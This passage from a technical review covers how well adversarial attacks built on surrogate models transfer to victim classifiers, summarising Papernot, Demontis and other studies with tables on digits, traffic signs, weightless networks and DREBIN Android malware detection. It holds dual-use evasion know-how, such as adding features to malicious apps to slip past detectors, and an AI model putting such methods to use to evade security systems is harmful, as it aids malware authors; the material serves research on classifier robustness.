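The choice of loss can make the approximation inaccurate even for a linear victim. In the worked example, the average input has a score of 10. The logistic loss has a tiny gradient there because the model is almost certain, so the linear formula predicts that a ten-point fall in the score will raise the loss by 0.00045. The loss actually rises by 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. Demontis and colleagues avoid the problem by using the score itself as the loss, which makes the formula exact. The choice between these losses doesn't change the cosine, but it can make $S$ misleading.

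With a curved victim, the gradient changes along the way. If it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error of the linear formula is at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$, and so

$$\Delta\ell\ \ge\ \varepsilon S R-\tfrac12 L\varepsilon^2$$

The right-hand side is positive only while $\varepsilon$ is below $2SR/L$, and its largest value is $S^2R^2/(2L)$. So halving the alignment halves the distance over which the attacker has a guarantee and cuts the largest guaranteed gain to a quarter. Dohmatob and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the share of inputs an attacker can flip, and show that a limit of this kind on the budget is unavoidable in general. An attack with a larger budget may still work, but the gradient at the starting point no longer explains why. This may not be a serious restriction in small networks. When Tramèr and colleagues included curvature in the calculation for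 a digit classifier, the best direction hardly changed.

The theory does not cover decision trees, which have no usable gradient. The formula implies that no attack on them can work, but a large enough change will carry an input past a threshold. The derivation also does not account for limits on feature values. If a feature is already at its maximum, or the attacker cannot alter it without breaking the program or message, the attacker cannot make that part of the planned change. The relevant cosine is then the one computed over only the features the attacker can still change.

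### Bounds that go beyond a single gradient

*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that do not share weaknesses, replaced the approximation with upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. For a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong label, the lower bound has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$, where $\underline S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input and $C$ and $k$ depend on the models and the budget. The error rates of both models reduce $C$, so accuracy does affect this bound. The effect comes from the paper's definition of transfer, which requires both models to label the unaltered input correctly.

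The bounds are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. For example, any successful attack transfers between two identical models, yet the full lower bound is zero or less whenever its denominators are positive. The more useful result is that a low cosine between the models' gradients guarantees little transfer only when both models are also smooth. Without smoothness, attacks can still transfer, because two jagged boundaries can run close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

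*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the gap between an adversarial example's success on a range of surrogates and its success on a range of possible victims. The gap is small if the two ranges respond similarly to adversarial inputs. This supports using varied surrogates, but the attacker cannot compute the bound without knowing what the victims are like. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, lists gradient similarity, smoothness and the error of surrogate ensembles among the factors identified by earlier theory. The paper's own guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the victim's gradient changes and covers a single gradient step.

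Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, offer something stronger, a guarantee of success within a fixed number of rounds for an attacker who can query the victim. Each round trains a surrogate on the victim's labels and attacks it. If the result fails on the victim, it joins the training data with the label the victim gave it, and the next search covers a smaller region around it. Let $r$ be the initial search radius, $t<1$ the factor by which the region shrinks, $\gamma$ a bound on the surrogate's gradient, and $c$ the margin by which the surrogate fits its training data. Transfer must then occur within about

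$$\frac{\ln(r\gamma/c)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. With their settings of $r=0.125$ and $t=0.99$, and with $\gamma=10$ and $c=0.1$ for illustration, that is about 250. The proof works by contradiction. After enough failures the search region is so small that the surrogate, which fits the last failed point by a margin and cannot change quickly, has no room to change its label inside it. Yet the lemma assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the victim has no adversarial example near the input, that assumption must eventually fail, and the guarantee fails with it.

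## Laboratory tests of whether the surrogate's accuracy predicts success

Algebra alone can't show how closely accuracy and alignment go together in models that people actually train. The view that accuracy matters little goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), whose method *Transferability in Machine Learning* later refined. Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates on labels assigned by the victim model and used them to attack classifiers in their laboratory and services hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

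### Training a surrogate on the victim's labels

The attacker begins with a small set of inputs $S_0$ that resemble the victim's, such as ten images of each digit, and picks a type of model that suits the task. In each round $\rho$ the attacker asks the victim to label every input in the set, trains a surrogate from scratch on those labels, and uses the surrogate to create new inputs for the next round:

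$$S_{\rho+1}=\big\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big):x\in S_\rho\big\}\cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the label that the victim gave $x$, and the Jacobian $J_F(x)$ holds the slope of each of the surrogate's class outputs with respect to each feature. The attacker takes the signs of the row for the victim's label and moves each feature by $\lambda$ (usually 0.1) in the direction of its sign. The old inputs stay in the set. Suppose the surrogate has the weights of the toy mail filter, and the victim has labelled the message $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.8)$ as spam. The spam output rises with sales words and links and falls with past correspondence, so the next query is $(0.7,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

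The technique rests on the idea that the surrogate needs more labels along the directions in which its output changes. It aims to approximate the victim's decision boundary with few queries, and Papernot and colleagues state that it is "not designed to maximize the substitute DNN's accuracy" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Querying every possible input would copy the victim completely, but this would take $K^M$ queries for $M$ features with $K$ possible values each. Surrogates trained instead on the victim's labels for random noise images failed to learn.

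In the toy example, the new message lies further from the surrogate's boundary than the old one, with a spam probability of 0.71 instead of 0.62. A negative step would give $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.7)$ and a probability of 0.52, almost on the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds made the surrogate agree with the victim more often. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range, where clipping undoes the change. The toy example suggests that backward steps may also help by putting queries close to the boundary that the surrogate has to learn.

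### The traffic-sign test

Papernot and colleagues based their claim about accuracy on a test with photographs, each with 3,072 features, of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The victim was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, and it was trained on 35,000 images. They trained three surrogates for six rounds. Two started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42 per cent accuracy, while the third started from 500 and reached 60.12 per cent. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.3$ fooled the surrogates almost every time, and the victim misclassified between 64.24 and 69.03 per cent of the altered images. The least accurate surrogate did at least as well as the others. Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability".

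Three surrogates at two levels of accuracy are too few to estimate a correlation. But two of them, one 60 per cent accurate and the other 71 per cent, can be compared more directly because the paper's appendix lists the same layers for both. They started from different amounts of data, and attacks transferred no less well from the less accurate one. Each surrogate was trained only once, so chance may have affected the results.

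The transfer rates include any signs that the victim would have misread anyway, and Papernot and colleagues do not report the victim's error rate on unaltered signs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, and describes this as standard practice. If the victim misread 5 per cent of the signs both before and after the attack, excluding them would lower the lowest transfer rate from 64 to about 62 per cent. The change would be much the same for all three surrogates, so it would hardly affect the comparison between them.

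### Nine architectures on handwritten digits

A larger comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier as the victim, then trained nine surrogates with different layers, each for six rounds starting from 150 images. They attacked with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.4$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the number of filters or units in each layer.

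| Surrogate | Convolutional layers | Fully connected hidden layers | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the victim's architecture) | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid units) | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| L | 32 | 1000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
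| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |
| K | none | 1000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | none | 1000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |

Papernot and colleagues argued from these figures that the choice of architecture has a limited effect on transfer, but they did not compare the last two columns. Across the nine rows, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88, or 0.81 without surrogate A, the copy of the victim's architecture. The transfer rate was about two points higher for each extra point of accuracy.

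With so few surrogates, the uncertainty is large. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98 for all nine and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the eight. Even these intervals are calculated as if the surrogates were independent, although the surrogates share a victim and a training method.

Accuracy also varies with architecture, which makes their effects hard to separate. The three surrogates without convolutional layers have the three lowest accuracies and the three lowest transfer rates, while the copy of the victim's architecture is highest on both. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is $-0.26$ among the five other convolutional surrogates and about zero among the three without convolutional layers. However, accuracy varies by less than five points within each group, so noise from single training runs could easily hide a real relation. A plausible explanation is that convolutional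 surrogates respond to images more as the convolutional victim does, which makes them both more accurate and better aligned with it. The traffic-sign test fits this explanation, since transfer held up when accuracy fell but the architecture stayed the same. Neither experiment rules out an effect of accuracy itself.

Accuracy partway through training predicted transfer poorly. After two rounds, A was the least accurate of the nine surrogates, at 30.50 per cent, and G was the most accurate, at 72.88 per cent, but A finished first on transfer and G finished sixth.

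Papernot and colleagues also varied the augmentation step $\lambda$, which changed surrogate A's accuracy by no more than three points. But its transfer rate at $\varepsilon=0.25$ was 10.82 per cent with $\lambda=0.3$ and 22.35 per cent with $\lambda=0.1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the rates were 82.07 and 85.22 per cent, so doubling the budget mattered far more than the choice of step. A larger budget also narrows the gaps between architectures. The transfer rates of the eight surrogates that differed from the victim ranged from 43 to 66 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.4$, but levelled off at between 72 and 80 per cent as $\varepsilon$ grew. How much accuracy appears to matter therefore depends on the budget used to measure transfer.

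A further test compared the models' gradients. Since FGSM uses only signs, Papernot and colleagues counted, pixel by pixel over 10,000 images, how often the surrogate's and the victim's gradients were both positive. For every surrogate, they rejected the hypothesis that the two models' signs were independent, though with 10,000 images even a slight dependence is statistically significant. The signs matched most often near the centre of the image, on pixels relevant to the digit, and more often as training went on. Surrogates with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels on which the signs frequently matched. These patterns are close to what the FGSM formula requires, which is correct signs where the victim's slopes are steep. However, the test statistic does not rank surrogates by how well their attacks transfer. It was lowest for A, which transferred best, and highest for G.

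### Agreement with five kinds of victim

*Practical Black-Box Attacks* and *Transferability in Machine Learning* report how often surrogates and their victims gave digit images the same label. Each surrogate's training set started with 100 images and grew over nine rounds of augmentation. One of the five victims was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example.

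| Victim | Neural surrogate, fixed step | Neural surrogate, alternating step | Logistic regression, fixed step | Logistic regression, alternating step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 64.93% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 72.00% | 84.01% |
| Linear SVM | 79.68% | 83.79% | 71.56% | 82.19% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 38.44% | 34.14% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.83% | 85.67% | 70.74% | 71.02% |

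The neural surrogate agreed more often with every victim, including the logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues write that logistic-regression surrogates outperformed neural ones against logistic-regression and SVM victims. In their table, this holds only for the SVM, and only when they also limited the queries by augmenting a random sample of the inputs in later rounds (79.20 against 77.22 per cent). That sampling cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 and lowered agreement between a neural surrogate and a neural victim by about six points.

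The alternating step improved the surrogates' agreement with most victims but slightly reduced it with the decision tree, which both surrogates imitated badly. Papernot and colleagues suggest that a smooth model has difficulty learning the abrupt changes in a tree's output. They also tried SVM surrogates, with an augmentation rule adapted to SVMs. An SVM surrogate matched 79.80 per cent of an SVM victim's labels but only about 12 per cent of a neural network's or a logistic regression's, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits.

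Agreement contains less information beyond accuracy than one might hope. If the victim's accuracy is $v$ and the surrogate's is $s$, simple counting gives

$$s+v-1\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|s-v|$$

If a victim is 98 per cent accurate and a surrogate is 80 per cent accurate, they must agree on between 78 and 82 per cent of inputs. Accuracy and agreement can differ only on inputs where the victim makes mistakes. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) examined those inputs by measuring the share of the victim's errors that the surrogate also made. It found that surrogates vary from one training run to another mainly in how they reproduce the victim's mistakes, and that agreement did not exceed the victim's accuracy. Such a limit cannot explain the 34 per cent agreement with the tree, because all the classifiers in the 2016 study performed at least reasonably well on the digits.

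### Transfer from one kind of model to another

In a separate experiment, Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between the same five kinds of model. They trained one model of each kind on 50,000 digit images with their true labels, so no model had learned from another's outputs. They used FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on the neural network, the logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier. For the SVM, they used a step perpendicular to its boundary that made the total change about the same size.

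Samples made on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43 per cent of the time, the decision tree 87.42 per cent, and an ensemble that took a vote of all five models 44.14 per cent. They transferred better than samples made on the neural network to every kind of victim except the neural network itself. Papernot and colleagues had included the neural network for its state-of-the-art performance and logistic regression for its simplicity, so a ranking by accuracy would have predicted the opposite order. However, the two surrogates differ in technique as well as accuracy, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

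The neural network misclassified far fewer of the samples, between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent depending on their source model. Samples made with logistic regression caused fewer errors than those made with the network's own gradient, so their transfer rate was below 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the tree and 91 per cent for the SVM. Poor alignment is only part of the explanation. There was one model of each kind, so the range includes the network's white-box attack on itself. One-step FGSM with this budget therefore failed on more than 60 per cent of images even with full access to the victim.

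At the other extreme, the decision tree misclassified at least 47 per cent of the samples from every source. This may reflect the tree's fragility more than the surrogates used. Testing random changes of the same size could have helped check this, but the study did not do so. Samples made with the tree as the surrogate are hard to compare with the rest because their total change was less than a tenth as large.

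Success rates also varied widely when the surrogate and victim were the same kind of model. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images and attacked with $\varepsilon=0.3$. Attacks made on one logistic regression fooled another more than 94 per cent of the time, while attacks made on one neural network fooled another at least 49 per cent of the time. A linear surrogate is evidently very informative about a linear victim, even when they share no training data.

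### SVM surrogates in 2017

Although the SVM failed to learn from queries, it can still be an effective surrogate for an attacker who has labelled data. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained five SVMs with radial basis function kernels on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used each to attack the other four. The victims misclassified 65 to 72 per cent of the attack samples. Attacks between linear SVMs succeeded 54 to 71 per cent of the time, which Han and Rubinstein contrast with about 40 per cent in the 2016 work. When they used the kernel SVMs to attack a radial basis function network, the rate was 61.3 to 69.1 per cent. A white-box attack on that network with the same method succeeded 74.1 per cent of the time, so attacking through surrogates preserved most of the success rate.

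The five kernel SVMs were all between 94.8 and 95.2 per cent accurate, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether accuracy predicts success within one kind of model. The linear SVMs were about six percentage points less accurate, yet their transfer rates overlapped with those of the kernel SVMs, though each surrogate was attacking a model of its own kind.

The attack method affects how useful a model's gradient is. A common method lowers the score of the class the model currently predicts. In a kernel SVM this can also lower the runner-up's score, so that the runner-up never overtakes it. Han and Rubinstein instead followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. On a kernel SVM that was 94.8 per cent accurate, the common method fooled the model itself only 24 per cent of the time, while the ratio method succeeded every time. A smoother kernel SVM was only 87 per cent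 accurate, but the common method fooled it 92 per cent of the time. An attacker limited to the common method might therefore get a more useful gradient from the less accurate model.

The definition of success was lenient. The surrogate altered each image in 15 steps, and the attack succeeded if the victim misclassified the image at any of them. Only 7 to 11 percentage points of the transfer rate came from images that the victim misclassified before the surrogate did. Most successes required altering the image past the surrogate's decision boundary, which is consistent with the advice of Demontis and colleagues.

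### Small neural surrogates against weightless networks

These tests are all nine or ten years old, and most used a one-step attack on digit images. More recently, in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used small neural surrogates to attack a model that has no gradient. A weightless neural network turns each feature into a few bits, splits the bits into groups, and records in lookup tables which patterns occurred in the training examples of each class. It gives a new input the label of the class whose tables contain the most of its patterns. With four bits per pixel, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a pixel value of 0.7 becomes 1110, and a change that crosses no threshold has no effect.

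The surrogate had two hidden layers of 256 units. Coutinho and colleagues trained it on the original digit images to reproduce the victim's score for each class, so their attacker got more information from each query than a label alone would provide. They ran four gradient attacks on the surrogate, changing each pixel by at most 0.15: FGSM, PGD, an iterated version of FGSM called BIM, and MI-FGSM, which also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The transfer rates are averages over three runs.

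| Bits per pixel in the victim | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | PGD | Pixels whose bits can change within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87% | 8.69% | 7.43% | 4.18% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.09% | 13.57% | 15.00% | 8.22% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 21.15% | 30.99% | 25.45% | 17.12% | 10.3% |
| 6 | 23.61% | 35.66% | 39.68% | 30.80% | 100% |

The denominator includes only images that the victim first classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the surrogate, so it is narrower than in the 2016 work. The attacks fooled the surrogate on 89 to 95 per cent of the images that the victim first classified correctly. If none of the remaining images fooled the victim, the highest rate in the table would drop from 39.68 per cent to about 37 per cent when measured over all images that the victim first classified correctly.

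Coutinho and colleagues report neither the surrogates' accuracy nor their agreement with the victims, so the study cannot show whether either correlates with attack success. But differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain a four- to sevenfold rise in transfer. The victims' accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 95.0 per cent, and the surrogates were about equally easy to fool throughout. The main difference was how finely the victim divided pixel values. In the test images, 81 per cent of pixels are zero, and a change of 0.15 moves such a pixel past the lowest threshold only with six or more bits. With fewer bits, the surrogate's gradient directs much of the change to pixels where it cannot affect the victim.

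An attack's success on the surrogate did not predict how well it would transfer either. With four bits, PGD succeeded against the surrogate more often than FGSM did (94.23 per cent versus 91.27 per cent) but transferred less often.

The victims were much less robust than the low transfer rates suggest. Coutinho and colleagues also ran a search that queried the victim's scores and moved single pixels just across a threshold, with the length of the whole change capped at 3. Of the images first classified correctly, it fooled the one-bit victim on 60.2 per cent and the six-bit victim on 94.8 per cent. The gap between these rates and the transfer rates does not measure the surrogate's shortcomings alone, because the search had a different budget and could change a pixel by more than 0.15. The surrogates' directions were still much better than chance, since random changes of 0.1 per pixel lowered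 the four-bit victim's accuracy only from 94.80 to 94.71 per cent.

The advantage over random noise was smaller on three intrusion-detection datasets. When each feature could change by at most 0.3, the standard weightless detector labelled 48 per cent of malicious samples as normal after FGSM on a neural surrogate, compared with 32 per cent after random noise. These averages cover many detector settings and include samples that the detector would have missed unaltered. The altered feature lists also may not correspond to traffic that could exist.

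## Experiments that vary the surrogate's complexity

In most of the laboratory comparisons so far, surrogates that differed in accuracy also differed in architecture or training. Demontis and colleagues instead trained two versions of each kind of classifier, one with weak regularisation and one with strong, at settings that made them about equally accurate. Regularisation penalises large weights during training, so the strongly regularised version is less able to fit the quirks of its training data. The researchers call this version less complex.

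### Ten surrogates for 8s and 9s

Demontis and colleagues first tested classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s in images of 784 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The surrogate and the target each had their own 5,900 labelled training images, and the attacker made no queries to the target. The researchers altered 1,000 test images and repeated the experiment ten times on different splits of the data.

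The budget limited the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one. The attack followed the surrogate's gradient in many steps and used the whole budget. To reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local optimum, the attack on nonlinear surrogates ran from two starting points, the original image and a point within the budget in the direction of a random image of the other digit.

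The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, logistic regressions, neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and ridge classifiers, which are linear models fitted by least squares with a penalty on the size of their weights. The victims were the same ten models plus two random forests of 30 trees, one with unlimited depth and one with at most eight levels. Forests have no gradient, so they served only as victims.

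In the table, $C$ is the weight that training gives to errors on the training data, so a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation. For $\alpha$ and weight decay, larger values mean stronger regularisation. The alignment column compares two models with the same settings, one trained on the victim's data and the other on the attacker's. The last two columns give the average error of the twelve victims after a change of length 2, including the 1 to 3 per cent of images that each victim misclassified before the change.

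| Surrogate | Setting | Error on unaltered digits | Alignment with a separately trained copy | Victims' error, all surrogate data | Victims' error, a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | $C=100$ | 3% | 0.14 | 22% | 41% |
| Linear SVM, strong | $C=0.01$ | 2% | 0.88 | 69% | 64% |
| Logistic, weak | $C=10$ | 2% | 0.25 | 31% | 51% |
| Logistic, strong | $C=1$ | 2% | 0.51 | 51% | 57% |
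| Ridge, weak | $\alpha=1$ | 3% | 0.18 | 21% | 18% |
| Ridge, strong | $\alpha=10$ | 3% | 0.47 | 43% | 39% |
| RBF SVM, weak | $C=100$ | 1% | 0.67 | 57% | 57% |
| RBF SVM, strong | $C=1$ | 1% | 0.87 | 68% | 64% |
| Neural network, weak | no weight decay | 1% | 0.65 | 56% | 55% |
| Neural network, strong | weight decay 0.01 | 2% | 0.80 | 66% | 58% |

When trained on all the surrogate data, the strongly regularised surrogate in each pair caused more errors than the weakly regularised one against every one of the twelve victims. Matching the victim's algorithm and settings exactly did not make up for weak regularisation. Against the weakly regularised linear SVM, a surrogate with identical settings caused 27 per cent error, while the strongly regularised one caused 80 per cent. Against the weakly regularised neural network, the strongly regularised linear SVM caused 68 per cent error, compared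 with 60 per cent for a surrogate network with the victim's own settings.

Demontis and colleagues ran a binomial test on each pair at length 1, counting the repetitions in which the strongly regularised surrogate caused more errors. All five p-values were below 0.01, which is possible with ten repetitions only if the same version caused more errors in every one. The repetitions reuse the same pool of images, so they are less independent than the test assumes, but such consistent results in all five pairs are unlikely to be due to chance.

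The difference is much smaller with a larger budget. At length 5, the weakly and strongly regularised networks caused 94 and 95 per cent error, and only the linear pairs still differed widely.

### Why strong regularisation helped

The alignment column suggests a simple explanation. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs, trained on separate samples of the same digits, were both about 97 per cent accurate, but the cosine between their weight vectors was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. Many pixels are black in nearly every 8 and 9, so the training data give little information about the weights on those pixels. Weak regularisation probably lets a few unusual images set these weights, and the attacker then uses part of the budget to change pixels that have little effect on the victim's output.

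The numbers fit this account closely. Suppose each weight vector is a direction common to all models of that kind, plus noise from its own training sample. A weakly regularised model $H$ and a strongly regularised model $L$ should then have the cosine

$$\cos(H,L)\approx\sqrt{\cos(H,H')\,\cos(L,L')}$$

where $H'$ and $L'$ are copies trained on other data. For the linear SVMs that gives $\sqrt{0.14\times0.88}=0.35$, and the measured values were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which of the two was the surrogate. For logistic regression the formula gives 0.36 and the measurements were 0.35 and 0.37. A noisy victim is therefore easier to predict with a stable surrogate than with an equally noisy one.

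The linear SVMs also provide a test of the claim that a transferred change of length $\varepsilon$ has about the same effect as a white-box change of length $\varepsilon\cos\theta$. Against the weakly regularised SVM, a change of length 2 from the strongly regularised surrogate should have the effect of a white-box change of length $2\times0.32=0.64$, and a change of length 5 from the weakly regularised surrogate should have the effect of one of length $5\times0.14=0.70$. The victim's error was 80 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

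Noise in the direction of the gradient explains more of these results than local optima do. The widest gaps in the table are between linear models, whose scores have no local optima. For the neural networks and RBF SVMs, which can have them, the strongly regularised version gained only 10 or 11 points. Demontis and colleagues put more emphasis on the unstable local optima in a complex surrogate's loss. They estimated the variance of each surrogate's loss over ten training sets and found that surrogates with higher variance transferred worse.

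Cutting the surrogate's data to a fifth did little harm, which Demontis and colleagues found surprising. The strongly regularised surrogates lost between four and eight points, except for logistic regression, which gained six. The weakly regularised linear SVM and logistic regression improved by about 20 points. One possible reason is that $C$ multiplies the sum of the training errors, so the same $C$ regularises more strongly with a fifth of the examples. The ridge classifiers didn't improve, though, so this can't be the full explanation.

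Inputs need larger changes to cross the boundary of a strongly regularised surrogate. For two sample digits, the shortest successful changes had lengths of 1.7 and 2.35 on the strongly regularised linear SVM and 0.45 and 0.95 on the weakly regularised one. The difference was smaller for the RBF SVMs, with lengths of 1.1 and 2.9 under strong regularisation and 0.85 and 2.65 under weak regularisation. A strongly regularised model has smaller gradients, so its score changes more slowly as the input changes. This difference doesn't bias the comparison in the table, because the attacks there used the same budget on every surrogate. But an attacker who stopped at the surrogate's boundary would make a larger and more visible change with the strongly regularised surrogate, even though it is the better one.

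Smaller gradients also protect a victim model. In white-box attacks with perturbations of length 1, the weakly regularised linear SVM misclassified 96 per cent of digits and the strongly regularised one 19 per cent. Demontis and colleagues reported an average gradient size of 0.16 and a white-box error of 17 per cent for the weakly regularised RBF SVM, compared with 0.08 and 10 per cent for the strongly regularised one. Strong regularisation therefore makes a model harder to fool, but also easier for an outsider to imitate. At length 2, attacks built on a separately trained copy of the strongly regularised linear SVM caused 70 per cent error in the original, close to the 79 per cent caused by white-box attacks.

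### How well alignment predicted the damage

Demontis and colleagues measured alignment on unaltered test images for all 100 pairs of ten surrogates and ten differentiable victims. For attacks of length 1, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the error caused by the transferred attack to the error caused by a white-box attack. Alignment also had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the changes computed on the surrogate and on the victim. The 100 pairs share ten surrogates and ten victims, so the reported p-values (below $10^{-10}$) overstate the certainty, but the relation is strong.

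Even in this experiment, the more accurate kinds of model tended to be better surrogates. Across the ten surrogates, the rounded error rates in the table have a correlation of $-0.70$ with the damage at length 2. Yet the four kinds with a 2 per cent error rate ranged from 31 to 69 per cent damage, and the strongly regularised neural network did better than the weakly regularised one despite being slightly less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that surrogates of similar accuracy can differ widely, but because Demontis and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy in a narrow range, it can't show how much transfer would decline if accuracy fell to 70 per cent.

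A real attacker can't measure a surrogate's alignment with the victim, but anyone with enough data can train two copies of the surrogate on separate samples and compute the cosine between their gradients. On these digits, that would have been nearly as good as knowing the victim, since the correlation between the alignment and damage columns is 0.99. Ranking surrogates this way works here because all the models learned roughly the same direction and differed mainly in how noisily they learned it. The ranking was less reliable on malware data.

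### Android malware

DREBIN is both a dataset of Android apps and a method that extracts features from an app's manifest and disassembled code without running the app. *DeepTrust* (2025) calls the method the most popular framework for Android malware detection. Demontis and colleagues used about 120,000 legitimate apps and 5,000 malicious ones, counting an app as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it.

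Each app is described by about a million yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps, which lowered the detection rate by only 2 per cent on average. They trained the surrogate and target classifiers on 30,000 apps each. The settings were nearly the same as for the digits, but the networks had 200 hidden units.

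The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any, since removing one might break the malware. Demontis and colleagues set each victim's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate apps, and measured the share of malicious apps that scored below it. The table gives this share averaged over the twelve victims, with the weakly regularised surrogate first in each cell. Without an attack, the victims missed 5 to 13 per cent of the malware, about 8 per cent on average.

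| Surrogate pair (weak / strong) | 5 features added | 10 features added | 30 features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 14% / 20% | 24% / 34% | 43% / 62% |
| Logistic regression | 20% / 23% | 31% / 35% | 53% / 64% |
| Ridge | 15% / 19% | 18% / 28% | 25% / 44% |
| RBF SVM | 15% / 19% | 24% / 34% | 51% / 62% |
| Neural network | 21% / 21% | 35% / 35% | 58% / 62% |

The strongly regularised surrogates again did better on average. At 30 added features, the binomial tests gave p-values below 0.01 for three pairs and 0.02 for logistic regression and the neural networks. A p-value of 0.02 corresponds to nine wins in ten. Using a fifth of the surrogate data changed no surrogate's average at 30 added features by more than five points.

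The result was less uniform across individual victims than it was on the digits. At 30 features, the strongly regularised surrogate did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons, tied in three and did worse in eleven, all against weakly regularised victims or the strongly regularised ridge classifier. When the victim was the weakly regularised linear SVM and the attacker added ten features, the weakly regularised surrogate did better in every pair except ridge. Attacks built on the weakly regularised neural network evaded that victim 85 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a surrogate with the victim's own settings and 65 per cent for the strongly regularised SVM. An attacker who knows something about the victim's settings may therefore do better than one who simply regularises heavily.

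The ridge classifiers were noisy on the digits, but on malware they learned a different direction from the other models. The strongly regularised neural network was among the best surrogates on average, yet its attacks got only 13 per cent of the malware past the weakly regularised ridge classifier, which had missed 8 per cent before the malware was altered. The alignment between those two models was 0.03. When the weakly regularised ridge classifier was the surrogate, its attacks made five of the twelve victims catch more malware than before.

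Self-agreement is also an unreliable guide to attack success here. Two separately trained copies of the weakly regularised ridge classifier had an alignment of 0.53, about the same as for the weakly regularised logistic regression or neural network, but the ridge surrogate's attacks were less than half as successful. Over all ten surrogates, the correlation between alignment with a copy and average evasion at 30 features drops to 0.58. Low self-agreement suggests that a surrogate's attacks will do poorly, but high self-agreement doesn't ensure success, because the surrogate may have learned something that the victim doesn't use.

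Alignment with the victim also predicted transfer less well than it had on the digits. With five added features, its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box evasion was 0.69. This is probably because the cosine compares the slopes of all 5,000 features, while the attack adds at most five that the app lacks. Two models could therefore agree on the best few features to add but disagree about nearly all the others.

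### Fragile and sturdy forests

On the digits, every surrogate easily fooled the random forests. A change of length 1 caused 43 to 54 per cent error, even when it came from a surrogate that barely affected any other victim. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that called an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 grey levels. Training sets thresholds based on the values in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one class, its threshold ends up very close to black.

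The attack on digits changes almost every pixel slightly, so it almost always crosses some threshold on each path through a tree, largely regardless of how informative the surrogate is. Demontis and colleagues did not test random noise on the forests, which would have shown how much of the damage required a surrogate. The forests also reduce the differences between surrogates at small budgets. At length 1, the weakly regularised linear SVM caused 12 per cent error on average over twelve victims, but only about 5 per cent over the ten that weren't forests.

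On DREBIN, forests were the hardest victims to fool. With 30 added features, they missed between 2 and 15 per cent of the malware, compared with 5 per cent without an attack. Adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, so the attack can't exploit fine thresholds, and 30 changes among 5,000 features are unlikely to affect most of the trees in a forest. These results show that forests resist changes chosen on a different kind of model, but not how well they would resist an attack that searches the trees themselves.

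### Poisoning favours a matched surrogate

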